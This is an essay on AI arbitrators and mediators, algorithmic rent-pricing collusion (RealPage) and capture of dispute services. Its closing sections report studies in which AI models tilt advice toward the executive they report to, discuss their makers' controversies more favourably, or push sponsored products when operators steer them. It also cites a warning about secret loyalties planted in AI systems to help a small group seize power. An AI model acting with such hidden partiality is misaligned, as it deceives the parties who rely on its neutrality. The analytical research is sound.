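In the American case *LaPaglia v. Valve*, LaPaglia had lost an arbitration against the video-game company Valve and alleged that the arbitrator had relied on ChatGPT. The award contained claims that nobody had made in the case, such as one about horror elements on the children's platform Roblox. When a law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a human had written that passage, the response was that the wording suggested AI. LaPaglia's *Petition* (2025) added that the arbitrator had said he wanted to decide quickly because he had a trip to the Galápagos planned.

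This is weak evidence, because people also add facts from outside the record and ChatGPT's opinion about who wrote a paragraph proves very little. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Valve's reply that the petition itself attributed words to an 1853 case that doesn't contain them. In December 2025 the judge dismissed the petition because the sum at stake was too small for a federal court. She didn't rule on whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether he was allowed to.

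### Whether the arbitrator has to be human

French law explicitly requires arbitrators to be natural persons. Mayer Brown adds that a French court could annul an award that a person signed but an AI system decided. The Quebec Superior Court took a similar position, comparing AI tools to research assistants, who may help as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasoning.

The Quebec court reasoned partly that the parties had chosen a particular person and were entitled to his judgment. That reason would carry less weight if they had knowingly chosen an AI system. But the court also relied on the secrecy of deliberations and on public confidence in arbitration, and the parties can't waive public confidence on everyone else's behalf. The judgment therefore doesn't settle how a court would treat an award from a service like aiADR.

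American federal law is also unclear. The law professor Amy Schmitz told Bloomberg Government that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 basically requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, which might include an agreement to let a machine decide. She still doubted the legal force of an award that no human had signed off on.

From 1 January 2027, California law prohibits arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. They also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties. WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails* (2026) notes that the statute doesn't define where permissible help ends and delegation begins.

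The AI Arbitrator falls in that gap because it drafts the analysis and the award but a person approves them. While the bill was still before the legislature, the law firm Reed Smith (2026) thought it would keep the service out of arbitrations based in California. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the January version, *SB 574 (Umberg)*, makes the arbitrator responsible for the whole award even where AI tools "assist with the decision-making process", which suggests that legislators expected some assistance. After the bill became law, Mayer Brown still considered it an open question whether human review would be enough. Horton thinks federal law might override a state's complete ban on AI in arbitration.

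The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates the AI system and leaves the arbitrator's qualifications to national law. Its high-risk category covers systems that help a court interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The category also covers systems used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, which the act's preamble limits to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. A tool that drafts binding awards would therefore be high-risk. An AI mediator's status is less clear, because the settlement it proposes has no legal effect until the parties sign.

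High-risk systems are legal in the EU, but their providers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category.

### How well AI systems judge

Rules about human review matter less if the drafts are reliable, and experiments on this have had mixed results. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier study. They varied whether precedent supported the lower court's ruling and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent regardless of sympathy, while the judges' decisions had been influenced by sympathy but not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried different instructions, but none made the model decide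 more like the judges.

Whether this is a fault depends on the dispute. A builder and a bakery arguing over a payment clause may well prefer an arbitrator who applies the clause and ignores which of them is more likeable. An employee who missed a deadline because of illness may want one with more discretion.

In a harder test, several models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that they averaged 72% for factual correctness and less than 40% for legal reasoning. It also records the examiners' worry that the best answers, notably those of GPT-4.1, could look professionally drafted to a non-expert. These models are now well out of date, and newer ones would probably score higher. But the examiners' worry applies to any system that writes better than it reasons, because a reviewer can't rely on clumsy wording as a sign of poor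 reasoning.

Skilled advocacy is another possible source of error, especially in documents-only cases, where the arbitrator has only the written submissions to go on. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to study it, in which one model writes arguments for each side and another decides the case as an American, English or Irish court should. A good judge ought to respond to good arguments, so some persuadability is welcome. But two builders with identical contracts and facts shouldn't get different awards because one of them had a better writer.

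Both commercial services pair an AI system with a human reviewer, but none of these experiments tested that combination. An arbitration provider could test it fairly cheaply by planting mistakes in draft awards and counting how many its arbitrators caught.

### What parties gain and give up

The best argument for a binding AI decision on the builder's 12,000 euro claim is that he might otherwise get no decision at all. Suppose ordinary arbitration would cost him 15,000 euros, which he couldn't recover from the bakery. The bakery can then refuse to pay, knowing that he won't pursue the claim. A mediator can't help much, because the bakery loses nothing by rejecting every proposal. If AI makes arbitration 35% to 45% cheaper, his costs fall to between 8,250 and 9,750 euros. If he is sure to win, he now gains by bringing the claim, and the bakery has a reason to settle. ADR Chambers gives much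 the same reason for building aiADR, that small disputes often cost more to resolve than they are worth.

This benefit depends on removing the bakery's right to refuse, and that right was the second premise of the consent argument. The argument now depends on its first premise, that nobody has to use the service, which largely holds for now. The users are businesses, and a firm that hasn't already agreed to use it can decline after it knows what the dispute is about.

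But firms can also agree in advance to use the service, and the AAA expects to extend it eventually to consumer and employment disputes. An employee would then probably find the clause in a contract she had to sign to get the job. Lawyers who represent workers already think that employment arbitration favours employers. Her consent would be legally valid but poor evidence that she expected to benefit.

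Software agents increasingly buy services and accept terms without a human looking at them, according to National Law Review's *AAA Launches AI Ambassador Program as Dispute Resolution Enters the Agentic Era*. The person bound by a clause may therefore not have seen it. The AAA supports a standard that records a cryptographic fingerprint of the terms and links it to the payment, so the parties can later prove which terms applied. The parties can also use the standard to name a preferred way of resolving disputes. The record would prove that an agent accepted an arbitration clause, but not that the agent's owner would have accepted it.

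Automatic payment would weaken the loser's position further. If the 12,000 euros were in escrow and the award released them to the builder at once, as in the optional version of Forethought's arbitrator, the bakery would have to sue to get them back. The builder might have spent the money or gone bankrupt by then.

In the Quebec case, more than eight months passed between the award and its annulment. An escrow agent could avoid the problem by holding the money until the period for challenging the award, three months in Quebec, had ended and a court had decided any challenge. Honest winners would then have to wait, losing some of the speed that made the service attractive.

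Even this would do little for the bakery, because a court case over 12,000 euros could easily cost more than it recovered. A cheap appeal within the service would protect the bakery better. A human arbitrator would decide the case before any money was transferred, without seeing the AI system's draft.

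## When the parties agree and outsiders pay: shared pricing services

A right to refuse or appeal protects the firms in a dispute, but not the outsiders affected by their agreement. Suppose two bakeries supply all the bread for a town's cafés. Each crate costs 20 euros to bake, and at a price of P euros a crate, the cafés buy 100 − P crates a week. If the bakeries compete hard, the price falls to 20 euros, the cafés buy 80 crates and the bakeries make no profit. If both charge 60 euros, the cafés buy 40 crates and the bakeries make 40 euros on each, or 1,600 euros a week between them.

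The cafés lose more than the bakeries gain. They pay an extra 40 euros for each of the 40 crates they still buy, which is the bakeries' gain of 1,600 euros. They also give up 40 crates they would have bought at 20 euros. Those crates were worth between 20 and 60 euros to them, so they would have gained an average of 20 euros per crate, or 800 in total. The higher price therefore costs the cafés 2,400 euros a week.

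Without help, the bakeries would struggle to keep the price at 60. If they split the sales at that price, each earns 800 euros. A bakery that cut its price to 59 would win every customer and earn 1,599. Its rival would then go to 58, and the price would keep falling. This is much the same temptation as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with "cooperate" now meaning "charge 60". The delegated mediator that solved the dilemma also works here. It charges 60 for both bakeries if both delegate, and 20 for a bakery that delegates alone, so the other cannot make a profit. A bakery that expects its rival to delegate will therefore delegate too, and the mediator ends up managing a cartel.

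The consent argument doesn't rule this out, just as it didn't rule out the two gangs dividing a city. The cafés can refuse only by buying less bread. Dafoe and colleagues warned that pricing software might help firms collude, and the American rental market is the best-documented test of that warning.

### How rivals can align prices without meeting

Lawyers call this kind of arrangement hub-and-spoke collusion. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes a software version in which the developer of a pricing program is the hub and the competing firms that use it are the spokes. The firms don't have to talk to each other, because each deals with the developer. The developer may combine their private data in one central program, or it may sell every firm the same learning program, which happens to learn to keep prices high when it competes against copies of itself. Who is liable may depend on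 whether the firms knew that their extra profit came from collusion rather than, say, better forecasts of demand.

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest American seller of software that helps landlords set rents. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued it under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels and monopolies, and they later added six large landlords as defendants. They put RealPage's share of the market at about 80%.

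According to the government, the software collected private data from competing landlords, including applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. A landlord would normally have to guess at most of this. Renters often visit several buildings before choosing, and the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) argues that landlords who can't see each other's data compete harder for them. A RealPage executive told one landlord that competitors' data could help it identify a day when it might raise a rent by $50 instead of $10.

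Each morning, the software recommended a rent for every type of apartment in a building. The recommendation couldn't fall below a floor based on competitors' data, but it could rise above the matching ceiling. According to the amended complaint printed in the Federal Register (2025), a building's manager could accept all the recommendations at once but had to reject them one at a time, with a business reason for each; a RealPage adviser read the reasons and could take a disagreement to the manager's boss.

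Landlords could also let the software accept its own recommendations, within default limits of 3% a day and 8% a week. RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to switch this feature on with the limits set to zero. The software would then accept no changes, but landlords would only have to decide how far to widen the limits.

Landlords could reject the software's recommendations, and often did. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1% of it, and by that measure landlords accepted 40% to 50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. The government replied that more than 85% of final rents were within 5% of the recommendation. That is weak evidence of the software's influence, because a manager who ignored it might well have set a rent within that range anyway. But rents can rise even if landlords don't follow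 every recommendation, as long as the software moves most of them in the same direction.

A landlord's right to refuse a pricing service's advice does little for tenants. Landlords can reject advice that would hurt them, but they have no reason to reject advice that raises their profits at the tenants' expense.

The complaint also describes direct contact between competing landlords. In September 2020, a director at Camden asked an executive at LivCor how much LivCor was raising rents on renewal. Camden then raised its cap on renewal increases to match LivCor's gains. If these accounts are accurate, some landlords were also coordinating outside the software, which makes it harder to tell how much effect the software had by itself.

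RealPage denied wrongdoing and called the government's claims "devoid of merit", as Fortune (2024) reported. It has said that landlords make their own decisions about rent. No court has decided who was right, because the government and RealPage settled before a trial.

### The effect on rents

Pricing software could also help renters. A landlord who notices quickly that demand has fallen should cut rents sooner and leave fewer apartments empty. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tried to separate this effect from coordination. They used sources such as old press releases and industry surveys to work out which management companies had adopted pricing software, and matched this to rents and occupancy in the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019.

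A recession helps to distinguish the effects of faster pricing from those of coordination. Both raise rents in a boom, but in a recession faster pricing should lower rents and fill more apartments, while coordination should do the opposite. Calder-Wang and Kim found that between 2008 and 2010, buildings with the software charged less and filled more apartments than similar buildings without it. During the recovery, they charged more and had more empty apartments. The software therefore made rents more responsive to market conditions, and some renters benefited.

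But they also found signs of coordination. Where more of the neighbouring buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Faster pricing alone should instead move rents and occupancy in the same direction. Neighbouring buildings that used a competing program made no significant difference.

Rising costs in the same neighbourhoods could produce a similar pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim built a model of how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. They tested whether the rents were better explained by each landlord maximising its own profit or by all users of a program maximising their joint profit. The joint-profit assumption fitted better for both leading programs before 2017, when RealPage bought its main competitor. For the merged company, the test was inconclusive.

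They estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each apartment in 2019. For the 4.2 million apartments that used the software, that is about $1.3 billion a year, although they give the total as about $1.5 billion. Slides by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) give an estimate of $53 a month, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. They also warn that the result is not "forensic evidence" of price fixing, because they never saw the algorithms and can't explain how any coordination came about.

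The White House's Council of Economic Advisers had already produced a higher estimate of $70 a month and more than $3.8 billion for 2023, according to *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, from the housing advocacy group NLIHC. RealPage told Axios that the council's report was "riddled with flawed assumptions" (*Landlords' expensive software drives up cost for Richmond renters*, 2025).

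The council's estimate depends on how many renters a landlord loses by raising the rent. A building that raises its rent by 1% on its own loses about 4.8% of its demand, but if every building does so, total demand falls by only about 1.9%, because renters have fewer places to go. Landlords who act together can therefore charge more. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) takes both figures from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, so the council's estimate isn't independent of theirs. The council's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) makes clear that the council calculated what coordination would cost but didn't test whether landlords had coordinated, and that it left out any benefit from faster pricing.

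Landlords may also gain only a limited amount from coordinating. PYMNTS published an argument, based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, that nearly full buildings have little room for tenants who leave a more expensive building nearby. Such buildings are poor substitutes for each other even without an agreement, so coordinating adds less to their profits. This could explain why the $25 estimate is fairly small.

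Sharing information can change prices even if nobody colludes. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, propose a test based on a relative of correlated equilibrium, in which each player finds it worthwhile to follow a mediator's private advice. They work out which costs could explain the observed rents if landlords shared information but each followed their own immediate interest. If no plausible costs could, the landlords must have another reason not to cut rents, such as fear that rivals will punish them. The draft is preliminary, but the difference between sharing information and colluding matters for AI mediators, which would routinely give parties better information about each other.

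### What the settlements changed

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the terms RealPage accepted in November 2025. The software may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, except in narrow cases such as a new building with too little history of its own. RealPage may still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Existing models may not distinguish between areas smaller than a state, and future models may not distinguish between areas within the country at all.

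Other terms deal with the pressure on landlords to accept recommendations. RealPage can't reward landlords for accepting a recommendation or obstruct those who want to reject it. Each landlord sets its own limits for automatic acceptance, and recommendations must be able to fall below the floor by the same percentage that they can rise above the ceiling. A monitor selected by the government will check RealPage's compliance for three years at the company's expense, and government staff can inspect the code. The judgment lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four.

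A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. North Carolina's own case was still active then (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). The government has since proposed a settlement with Pinnacle, one of the six landlords, that would stop Pinnacle from agreeing with competitors to use the same pricing product. LivCor settled with nine states for $7 million (MLex 2026, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*).

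Renters received much more from their own lawsuits. In October 2026 a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). But Calder-Wang and Kim's lower estimate implies that renters overpaid more than three times that amount in a single year. If the estimate is roughly right, payments of this size may not deter the next group of landlords.

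Critics attacked the federal settlement from both sides. One told Common Dreams that it gave "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing" (*'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage*, 2025). Abbott worried that such cases would discourage firms from using efficient tools (*Legal Challenges to Algorithmic Pricing May Undermine Market-Process Improvements*, 2025). The first critic has a point, because competing landlords can still take advice from one company whose models learned from their pooled data. Abbott's worry also has some support, since the software seems to have lowered rents in the recession. But each landlord can still use the software with its own data and public data, so much of that benefit should survive.

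### Where courts and legislatures draw the line

American courts have been reluctant to treat shared pricing software as a conspiracy without more evidence. Guests sued Las Vegas casino hotels that had all licensed pricing software from the company Cendyn. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the guests in August 2025. They had not claimed that the software passed one hotel's confidential information to another, and by then they had dropped the claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves. The court saw only separate contracts under which each hotel bought pricing advice.

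A federal judge had dismissed a similar case against Atlantic City casino hotels in September 2024, and the guests appealed. The hotels had started using the software at different times and could reject its recommendations. The guests also hadn't convincingly alleged that it pooled the hotels' private data. Both rulings concerned what the guests had alleged, so neither court examined whether the software had raised prices.

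Morrison Foerster's *Information Sharing, Pricing Algorithms, and Antitrust Liability* reports that in a pricing-algorithm case, one federal judge accepted a claim of a "per se" violation, which is illegal whatever its effect on prices.

The pooling of private data is thus an important dividing line in these cases, partly because plaintiffs can prove it. But it is a less reliable guide to harm, because identical learning programs might keep prices high without sharing any data, and the cafés would lose the same 2,400 euros.

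European courts have dealt with an intermediary much closer to a traditional mediator. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings for producers of heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics. It also collected and passed on their sales figures, offered to moderate when they disagreed, and encouraged them to compromise. It argued that the ban on cartels didn't apply to it because it sold no stabilisers itself. In 2015 the European Court of Justice upheld fines totalling 348,000 euros because the consultancy had knowingly and actively helped the cartel. A facilitative mediator who helped the two bakeries agree on 60 euros would be in the same position, even though she had no power to impose the price.

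The European Court of Justice also considered what users of a shared system must do to avoid blame. Eturas ran an online booking system for Lithuanian travel agencies. In 2009 its administrator sent them a message about limiting discounts to 3%, and the system then applied the limit. An agency could still offer a bigger discount, but only by taking extra technical steps. The court ruled in 2016 that judges could presume an agency had joined the plan if it knew about the message and did nothing. Proof that Eturas had sent the message wasn't enough, since an agency might not have read it. An agency could rebut the presumption by objecting openly, reporting the plan to the authorities, or showing that it regularly gave bigger discounts.

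This makes silence risky for anyone whose AI delegate uses a shared service. The delegate might receive such a message and accept the default without telling its owner, and a court would then have to decide what the owner knew.

Two American states have passed laws aimed at shared pricing programs. Since January 2026, California has banned firms from using or distributing one as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and from coercing another firm into adopting its recommended price. The law covers programs that use competitors' data, public or private, and makes it easier for a lawsuit to survive an early motion to dismiss. New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only housing. It prohibits software that gathers data from several landlords and recommends rents to them, and a landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows such recommendations can also break the law. RealPage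 sued to block the New York law, arguing that it violates free speech.

### Whether a mediator could count outsiders

The harmful services all worked for firms that should have been competing for the same customers, and they influenced the price those customers paid. The government alleged that RealPage also used current private data from rivals, set defaults that favoured accepting its recommendations, and had staff follow up when clients departed from them. A mediator in the oven dispute also handles private information, but she uses it to divide 100,000 euros between a buyer and a seller, and their settlement has little effect on anyone else.

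Confidentiality and monitoring can help a cartel as well as an honest agreement, as Forethought feared. A funder who wants safer mediators has to consider who the users are and what they are settling, as well as the technology.

An AI mediator could in principle be designed to take outsiders into account. Suppose the bakeries' mediator counts each euro the cafés gain, meaning what the bread is worth to them minus what they pay for it, as w euros of profit. The best price is then (120 − 100w) / (2 − w).

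| Weight on the cafés (w) | Price per crate | Bakeries' weekly profit | Cafés' weekly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 47 | 1,422 | 1,422 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 3,200 |

Giving the cafés half weight removes only about a quarter of the harm. Giving them full weight removes all of it, but then the bakeries gain nothing by using the mediator, so they will choose one that ignores the cafés if they can. Being free to choose a mediator protects the bakeries from a bad one, but it also lets them avoid one that is fair to everybody else.

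A law could require mediators to use a certain weight, but someone would have to check that they did. The mediator would also need an honest estimate of what the bread was worth to the cafés, and the bakeries would have an incentive to understate it. The RealPage settlement relies on simpler rules about which data the software may use and what RealPage's staff may do. An inspector can check those without deciding what the rent should be. Forbidding mediators from helping competitors agree on prices at all would be simpler still.

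Such a ban would be too broad for other agreements that affect outsiders. Two factories might reasonably want help agreeing on how to share a road that runs past a row of houses. The residents could send a representative to the talks, or see the draft agreement before it took effect. The law already required something similar for RealPage's settlement with the government, which affected millions of renters who weren't parties to it. Anyone could comment for 60 days, and a judge then had to decide whether the settlement was in the public interest.

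The judge's review is narrow, since the government has broad discretion to settle and the judge doesn't ask which terms would be best for renters. It also took almost six months from filing to approval. An AI mediator that handled thousands of small disputes a day couldn't send each one through that process. It would need a way to recognise the few agreements that could seriously harm outsiders and pass them to somebody with the authority to block them.

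## Capture by owners, payers and frequent users

The mediator that fixed the price of bread harmed people outside the agreement. A mediator can also favour one party to an agreement over another, even though each is free to refuse it. Capture means that an intermediary comes to serve its owner, its payer or one class of users while presenting itself as neutral.

Suppose a printer can make a batch of paper bags for 40 euros, and the batch is worth 100 euros to the bakery. Both gain at any price between those figures. A neutral mediator proposes 70, which gives each of them a gain of 30 euros. A mediator who secretly favours the printer proposes 90. The printer then gains 50 and the bakery 10, but 10 is better than nothing, so the bakery accepts. The bakery's right to refuse protects it from a loss but does not guarantee it a fair share.

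The bakery may not even suspect anything. If it doesn't know the printer's costs, it can't rule out that the bags cost 80 euros to make, in which case 90 would be the neutral price. An alternative supplier protects it better. If another printer sells the same bags for 75 euros, no mediator can get the bakery to pay more than that.

### An arbitration company with ties to creditors

The best-known accusation of capture concerns the National Arbitration Forum, which the ABA Journal's *An AG's Quick Victory* described as the largest American company arbitrating overdue credit card debts. In July 2009 Minnesota's attorney general, Lori Swanson, sued it, alleging that it presented itself as neutral despite extensive ties to the debt collection industry, and that one of its owners, a hedge fund, linked it to a large debt collector called Axiant. The National Consumers League also said, in *NCL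 commends Minnesota attorney general for prosecution of arbitration firm* (2009), that the Forum marketed itself to lenders and helped them put arbitration clauses into their contracts.

Within a week of the lawsuit, the company agreed to give up consumer arbitration. It denied the allegations and kept other work, such as handling internet domain name disputes, according to Ballard Spahr's *NAF Agrees To Exit Consumer Arbitration Business* (2009). Because it settled, no court decided whether the ties existed or whether they had changed any awards.

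The case still shows how the routes to capture can overlap. A lender chose the arbitration company when it wrote the clause, sent it many cases and, if Swanson was right, might hire a debt collector with the same owner as the arbitration company. A debtor usually dealt with the company only once. Consumers did complain, and lawyers at Public Justice, who opposed the company, told Congress that month that they had been hearing from its users for more than ten years. But the business ended only after a state official with the power to sue took action.

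### Why frequent users win more often

Companies that arbitrate repeatedly tend to do better than those that arbitrate once. In *Employment Arbitration* (1997), Amsler (then writing as Lisa Bingham) counted an employer as a repeat player if it appeared in more than one case in her sample. Repeat players won significantly more often than employers with only one case. Employees who won against repeat players recovered 11% of what they had claimed, compared with 48% for those who won against other employers.

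Bingham's earlier study, *Is There a Bias in Arbitration of Nonunion Employment Disputes?* (1995), provides evidence against the view that arbitrators favor whoever pays them. Employees recovered a larger share of their claims than employers did of theirs. Both sides recovered a smaller share when the arbitrator charged a fee, apparently because those cases involved larger claims, which yield proportionally smaller awards.

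A low win rate can also arise without any bias. Suppose an employer faces 100 claims. Half are strong, with an 80% chance of success, and half are weak, with a 20% chance. If every claim goes to a hearing, employees win 50%. If an employer with an experienced legal department settles 40 of the strong claims first, employees win 18 of the remaining 60, or 30%, before the same arbitrators. Colvin (2011) found that employees won 21.4% of the 1,213 cases that ended in an award at the American Arbitration Association between 2003 and 2007. That is lower than the rates reported for court trials, but the gap does not by itself show bias, because the claims that reach an award may differ from those that reach trial.

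The law professors Andrea Chandrasekher and David Horton, in an abstract that Public Citizen reprinted, accept that the repeat-player effect is real but ask whether it comes from experience with arbitration or from the characteristics of the companies that arbitrate often. *Arbitration Nation Data from Four Providers* (2022) offers some evidence that experience matters. Plaintiffs' law firms that arbitrate often also do well, and in several settings hiring a lawyer with arbitration experience affects a plaintiff's chance of winning more than anything else. Arbitrators may still favor frequent customers, though, since some of those firms file hundreds of cases and are good customers too.

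### Knowing which arbitrator to avoid

Disputes between American investors and their financial advisers provide much better evidence, because the parties choose their arbitrator from a list that a computer draws at random. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) studied 4,699 of these cases from 1998 to 2019. For much of that period, each side could strike four of the ten names on a list and then ranked the rest.

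If both sides knew the arbitrators' records, the brokerage firm would strike the four most generous to consumers and the consumer would strike the four least generous, leaving the two in the middle. A consumer who doesn't know the records strikes at random while the firm still strikes the same four, so the remaining arbitrators all come from the six friendliest to the industry.

An arbitrator who was one standard deviation friendlier to the brokerage industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim. Industry-friendly arbitrators were 50% more likely to be chosen than consumer-friendly ones on the same kind of list. The firms' advantage grew with their experience and shrank when the consumer hired a specialist lawyer. Brokerage firms reportedly keep private rankings of arbitrators.

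Arbitrators also have a reason to adapt, because they are paid only if the parties select them. When only the firms know which arbitrators are generous, each arbitrator gains by being slightly less generous than the others. In Egan and colleagues' model, this competition shifts the whole pool towards the industry, even though the arbitrators' own views of a fair award are unbiased. The researchers estimate that appointing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by 8 points, or about 60,000 dollars. Roughly 60% of that increase would come from removing the firms' advantage in choosing arbitrators, and the rest from removing competition among arbitrators.

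The second part is less certain because the 40% depends on the model. Comparing arbitrators can show which are harsher, but not whether all have become harsher. If the model is right, some obvious reforms would backfire. For example, doubling arbitrators' pay would cut the average award by $45,000, because arbitrators would have more to gain from being selected. When both sides are well informed, competition to be selected pushes arbitrators towards neutrality.

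These consumers had an equal say in choosing the arbitrator, but it did them little good because only the other side knew what it was choosing. The consent argument's assumption that the parties gain together did not hold here.

### When bias makes a mediator more believable

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argued that a mediator sometimes has to be biased to be credible.

His reasoning applies to the dispute over the oven. The bakery must choose between making a token offer and offering 60,000 euros, and the mediator has formed an opinion, possibly mistaken, of the oven maker's records. If she only wants a settlement, she will say the records are good whatever she thinks, because the larger offer is certain to succeed. The bakery foresees this and ignores her. A mediator who would also like the bakery to pay less has a reason to tell it when she thinks the records are bad, so the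 bakery can believe her when she advises it to offer the 60,000 euros.

The bias has to be moderate, because a mediator who cared only about saving the bakery money would always recommend the token offer, and her advice would again be worthless.

Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Argentina's leaders knew that his sympathies were with Britain and didn't believe him. In 1999 Russia, which was friendly to Serbia, persuaded the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic that NATO was preparing a ground invasion, and he accepted a deal. The comparison fits the theory, but NATO had been bombing Serbia for months by then, and that may be much of the reason he accepted.

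In Kydd's model, the oven maker accepts a mediator who sides with the bakery if refusing would look like an admission that its own records are bad. So a party may agree to a mediator who is likely to hurt it, which is another reason to treat consent as weak evidence of benefit. A credible mediator also does not always reduce conflict. If the bakery was already inclined to offer 60,000 euros, an honest report that the records look bad might lead it to make a token offer instead and end up in a trial.

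Hörner and colleagues' impartial mediator did well in a similar setting because she could commit to a plan, which could include giving up. Kydd's mediator makes no such commitment and says whatever serves her aims. An AI mediator that followed a published program both parties could check would avoid much of Kydd's problem without having to be biased.

Later work narrows his claim. In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, Kydd considers a mediator who vouches for one party's trustworthiness to the other. Such a mediator is ineffective if she is biased towards one side or cares only about cooperation, although wanting to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for a limited amount of either. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues build on the original model and set out to test what else makes mediators credible. They argue that democratic states have more to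 lose by lying because their own press may expose them. Before Kydd's original article, Carnevale and Choi had drawn on laboratory research in *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes* to argue that a mediator closer to one side can be effective, especially if she behaves even-handedly.

None of this justifies capture. Kydd's mediator is useful because everybody knows whom she favours and can allow for it, but the printer's mediator depends on the bakery believing that she is neutral.

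### How an AI mediator could come to favour one side

The company that deploys an AI mediator writes its standing instructions, and small differences in them can matter. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight AI models how much a fictional company should cut from its research or marketing. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if income reached a target. In some versions, the company was slightly short of the target and a cut would secure the bonus; in others, it had already passed the target. All the models were told to be objective, but the researchers varied two sentences about whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and adjusted the request to match.

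When the company was short, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cuts that were 8.1 points deeper, on a scale where 100 means cancelling the spending, while those that reported to the auditor recommended cuts 4.3 points deeper. The 3.8-point difference is the part that depends on whom the model serves, and it is only marginally significant (p = 0.065, one-sided test). A follow-up with four of the models strengthens the evidence. A shortfall deepened their recommended cuts by 12.2 points when the bonus went to the executive they reported to, and by 4.2 points when it went to a colleague.

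The effect varied widely. Five models cut significantly more when their chief executive's bonus was at stake, and three did not. Most of the models tested were small or older. But nobody had told any of them to favour the executive, so a firm that set up an AI mediator as a member of its own customer service team might bias the mediator's proposals in its own favour without meaning to.

Training is another route to capture, and is harder to inspect. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on how they discussed 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own maker's controversies more favourably than other models did, after adjusting for each model's general positivity. On a scale where 1 would mean total favouritism, the effect ranged from 0.04 for OpenAI to 0.15 for xAI. The study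 found no such effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google.

They can't say why. A company might have trained its models to protect its reputation, or it might have included flattering internal documents in the training data without thinking about it. The models might also have developed the tendency on their own. At the four companies whose models showed the effect, the newest models showed it least, which could mean that the problem is fading or that newer models can detect when they are being tested. Discussing a news story is also quite different from dividing money. Still, a bakery in a billing dispute with an AI company would be unwise to let that company's model mediate.

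The choice of model can favour one role even if nobody has a stake in the outcome. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measured how AI delegates acting for buyers and sellers divided the gains from trade. The buyer's share ranged from 52.7% to 91.4% across Alibaba's Qwen models. In the paper bag example, those shares mean prices of about 68 and 45 euros. Each delegate was bargaining for one side, so the figures don't show that a mediator built on the same models would lean the same way, but a printer still has reason to ask which model the mediator uses.

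Payment creates a more familiar conflict of interest. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after the operator gently steered them towards it. Customers can also be easy to steer. In experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book when an AI agent promoted it, compared with 22.4% when a search engine did. A mediation service that charges per case has a milder version of the advertiser's incentive, because it needs to please whoever decides where the next case goes.

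The party that chooses the AI service will often be the one that can see the outcomes. A company with thousands of disputes can record which service gives it the best terms and write that service into its contracts, much as brokerage firms rank arbitrators. If the service then tunes its model to keep such clients, it may come to favor them, as arbitrators do when they compete to be chosen, even if nobody asked for a biased system. Customers with one dispute each can't compare services this way unless somebody pools their results.

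### Secret loyalties

All these routes can produce bias by accident, but a secret loyalty is deliberate. Someone makes an AI system advance the interests of a particular actor, such as a government or an AI company executive, without disclosing it. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warned that a small group could use such systems to seize power, and recommended that AI projects audit for secret loyalties.

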